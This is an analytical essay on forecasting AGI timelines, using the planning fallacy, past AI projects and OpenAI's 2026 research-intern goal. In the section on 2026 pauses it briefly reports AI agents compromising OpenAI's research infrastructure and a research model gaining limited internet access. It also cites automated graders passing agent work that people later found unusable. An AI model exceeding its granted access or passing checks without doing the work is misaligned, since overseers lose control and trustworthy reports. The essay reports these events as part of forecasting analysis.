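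The average number of successes is two in every row. As the correlation rises, the projects become more likely to succeed or fail together. The number of companies trying to build AGI is therefore a weaker reason to expect it soon if their approaches are similar. The leading companies all train large language models with reinforcement learning, so if that can't produce AGI, most of them will probably fail.

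Having many projects also makes the date of the first success easier to predict. Suppose every project will succeed, and each is equally likely to take any time from 6 to 30 months. A single project then takes 18 months on average, with a standard deviation of about seven months. The first of ten independent projects to finish takes about eight months on average, with a standard deviation of about two months.

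### Why projects surprise their own leaders

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even their estimates for the case where everything went as badly as it possibly could averaged only 49 days.

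Research projects are also hard to predict because nobody can plan time for a problem they don't yet know about. Even known steps add up to more risk than people expect. If a plan has five steps, each with an independent 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is about 33 percent.

A project's progress can also depend on a few decisions by a few people. In a spring 2026 interview quoted in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI sets aside a large share of its computing power for the methods it thinks will scale best, even when spreading it among smaller projects would bring quicker gains. The company pulls ahead if those methods work, but has less to fall back on if they don't. Pachocki also said coding products had been secondary to OpenAI's main priorities. Anthropic entered that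 market early and did very well.

Finally, a project may stop for reasons that have little to do with whether its method works. Funders can lose patience, as the British government did in the 1970s when it cut support for AI research after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Companies may also halt training because of a safety incident, as OpenAI did twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

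### Three earlier projects

| Project | Aim | Planned time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal (1955) | A significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves | Two months, ten people | A founding event for the field, but no such advance that summer |
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982) | Computers that reason with logic, hold large stores of knowledge and converse with people | Ten years | Working parallel computers, but not the conversation, and few customers |
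| Cyc (United States, 1984) | A hand-written store of common sense that would let a computer learn the rest by reading | About ten years | Still under construction four decades later |

The Dartmouth proposal was more modest than people often suggest. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", not that all of them could be solved. They were still far too optimistic, because they couldn't yet see how many subproblems each problem contained. One of the problems was getting machines to use language, and it took more than sixty years for machines to do that well.

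Japan's Fifth Generation programme suffered from an early decision to commit to logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules, and to special machines for running it. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that few companies wanted the special ones. The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the programme was ending after spending more than $400 million, without meeting many of its goals. Its engineers did build the machines, so a forecast about the hardware alone would have looked much better.

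Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, underestimated how much work the project would take. In 1986 he estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. By the time he died in 2023, it contained tens of millions of rules and facts, and it still couldn't learn most of what it needed by reading. The two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of entry, but his estimate was too low by a factor of roughly a hundred.

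These three projects are famous partly because they disappointed people, so they make large projects seem to fail more often than they do. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and announced in 2003 that it had finished, two years early. Its scientists already had a method for reading DNA and mainly needed to make it faster and cheaper. In 1984, nobody had a comparable method for giving a machine common sense. An AGI project falls somewhere in between, because companies know how to improve their models but don't know whether the same methods will be enough to reach AGI.

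### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set two dated goals that provide the best recent test. Altman said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a legitimate AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes his warning that "we may totally fail at this goal".

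Other people made the goals sound more certain. The Information reported them at the time as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki of what OpenAI expected. According to Constantin, Altman also described the intern goal as a company prediction when he announced success at a conference on 29 September 2026. "Plausible", like Amodei's "could happen", isn't a probability, so the forecast has no definite Brier score.

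The description of the intern changed as well:

| When | Source | What the intern would do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pachocki, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East paraphrased him | Handle whole pieces of work from start to finish and reliably propose follow-on experiments |
| March 2026 | MIT Technology Review | Work as an "autonomous" intern on tasks that take a person a few days |
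| Spring 2026 | Pachocki, in an interview | Carry out specific technical ideas, such as running an evaluation differently |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days |

*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) uses the word "autonomous". By September, that had become "under human direction". The final definition also doesn't require the intern to propose experiments. Both changes made the goal easier to reach. But Pachocki had already said in the spring that he didn't expect a system that year that could act on an instruction like "Go solve alignment", so OpenAI didn't simply relax the goal after seeing the results.

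On 6 September OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. Most of its evidence was about how much researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. (In November, Udinmwen reported that some were using up to $23,000 worth.) Agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'.

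These figures show that researchers found the agents useful enough to run constantly, but they don't show how much the agents achieved. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures the work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent that works for eight hours adds the same amount to the total whether it succeeds or fails. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company had much more computing power by then, so the agents may not be the main reason.

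The results on longer tasks were weaker. Success rates rose from January to July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once. At the September conference, an OpenAI research lead said the company's models could complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without help.

If agents finish a third of eight-hour tasks and 46 percent of three-hour tasks (OpenAI's November figure for tasks of two to four hours), METR's formula, fitted to those two points, gives a success rate of about 22 percent for tasks of three working days. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different months and perhaps from different kinds of task. The same curve implies a 50 percent time horizon of just over two hours for unaided work inside OpenAI, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks.

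Another problem is that OpenAI used an AI agent to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Automated grading can be far too generous. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of a set of software tasks, but when people reviewed some of its work, they found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Current models are much better, and OpenAI's grader could evaluate more than test results, but OpenAI's case would be stronger if people outside the company had checked a sample.

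Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The system probably does meet the September definition, which allows human help and sets no minimum success rate. It is much less clear that the system worked autonomously for days and reliably proposed the next experiment.

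Meeting the first goal is only weak evidence that the second will be met. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. In August, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. That share may understate their contribution, since a good research plan can be much shorter than the code it leads to. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that in the spring, Pachocki still wouldn't let AI design a whole complex system, although it could do a week's worth of his coding over a weekend.

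### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI reached its first goal on time despite an interruption. On 20 July it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and announced the pause in August. It paused again after declaring success. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

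The first pause probably made little difference to the intern, because researchers could keep using agents that OpenAI had already trained. Restrictions on one model can leave a company's total activity almost unchanged. After OpenAI tightened security around Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Other models received 17.2 percent more, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2 percent.

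Pauses are a bigger threat to the goal for March 2028, which probably depends on models that OpenAI has yet to train. The two pauses in 2026 lasted a total of about 25 days in a single quarter. If OpenAI lost 25 days every quarter, it would lose about five months of training on its strongest models between October 2026 and the end of March 2028. Shifting computing power to smaller models would make up for some of the lost training, but perhaps not the most important part.

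Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more interruptions. In an essay that Kahn describes, he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, and wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He is therefore aiming for March 2028 while arguing for a policy that could make OpenAI miss that date. Both positions are reasonable, but a forecaster has to consider them together, and the chance of a slowdown is partly up to Pachocki.

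### What people inside a company know

Employees see results months before anyone else. In the spring, Pachocki said OpenAI was on track for its intern because its staff were already using Codex, its coding agent, for most of their programming. "I think we have the pieces," he added. OpenAI announced success about six months later, though his forecast could have turned out to be a typical case of the planning fallacy.

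Employees also have reasons to be optimistic. People who doubt a project are less likely to join it, and those who join often own shares in the company. When OpenAI announced its research goals, it also described plans for about $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, so it needed investors to believe in rapid progress. Even without these incentives, the planning fallacy would affect staff more than outsiders, since Buehler and his colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's.

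Yet OpenAI has also been too cautious. Its *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026 the company announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Optimism can't explain an underestimate. The company's leaders didn't know how far their methods would take them in mathematics, even though they could see results that nobody else could.

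Outsiders can be wrong about basic facts, such as how much computation was used to train a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates were typically too high. Suppose an outsider's estimate for a model was five times too high. Training computation has been growing about fourfold a year, so the error equals about 14 months of growth. The outsider would also attribute to chips some of the progress that came from better algorithms, and might expect a chip shortage to slow progress sooner than it would.

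Outsiders can do a good job of comparing a project with similar ones, which Kahneman called taking the outside view. He learned its value while helping to write a school textbook in Israel. His team expected to finish in about two years. He then asked a colleague, an expert on curricula, how other teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years, but he hadn't thought to use this information when he too predicted about two years. The book took eight years.

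It is hard to decide which earlier projects are similar enough to an AI project to help predict its success. A simple version of Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n earlier attempts. Counting Dartmouth, the Fifth Generation and Cyc as three attempts with no successes gives OpenAI a 1/5, or 20 percent, chance of having an automated researcher by March 2028. Counting only OpenAI's own intern goal, with one success in one attempt, raises the chance to 2/3, or 67 percent. Neither figure is very reliable, because the older projects used very different methods, while the intern goal was easier and OpenAI graded it.

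### What makes a project's goal checkable

A company's goal needs more safeguards than an ordinary forecast because the company controls both the system and most of the evidence about it. OpenAI still has time to add safeguards to its March 2028 goal of an automated researcher. It could publish a full definition of "automated researcher" now and keep it unchanged, so that nobody has to work out later which of several descriptions counted. The definition should include a minimum success rate, a cost limit and a rule about human help, since someone who corrects an agent halfway through may have done the hardest part of the task.

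An outside group could choose the tasks in advance and keep them secret until the test. It would need a fair number of tasks to get a precise result. METR's figure of 38 percent had a margin of 19 points on either side, which is too wide to show whether an AI completes half of its tasks. About a hundred tasks would reduce the margin to ten points. Skilled researchers should attempt some of the same tasks, and judges should grade the results without knowing which came from AI.

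The test would be expensive if each task took a researcher weeks, which is a good reason to begin before the deadline. OpenAI would also have to let the outside group use its unreleased models, much as Anthropic gave METR access to its staff and data.

As an easier check, Gear Live suggests looking at whether OpenAI releases better models faster than it used to. This would measure something people care about, but a company can delay a release for safety or commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with its update to Astra. Releases could therefore be slow in a year when research progresses rapidly.

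OpenAI should also say beforehand whether a safety pause extends the deadline. The simplest rule is to keep the date fixed and record any pauses beside the result. If the company paused training for three months and had its automated researcher in June 2028, it would have missed its date, but its estimate of how long the work would take would have been about right.
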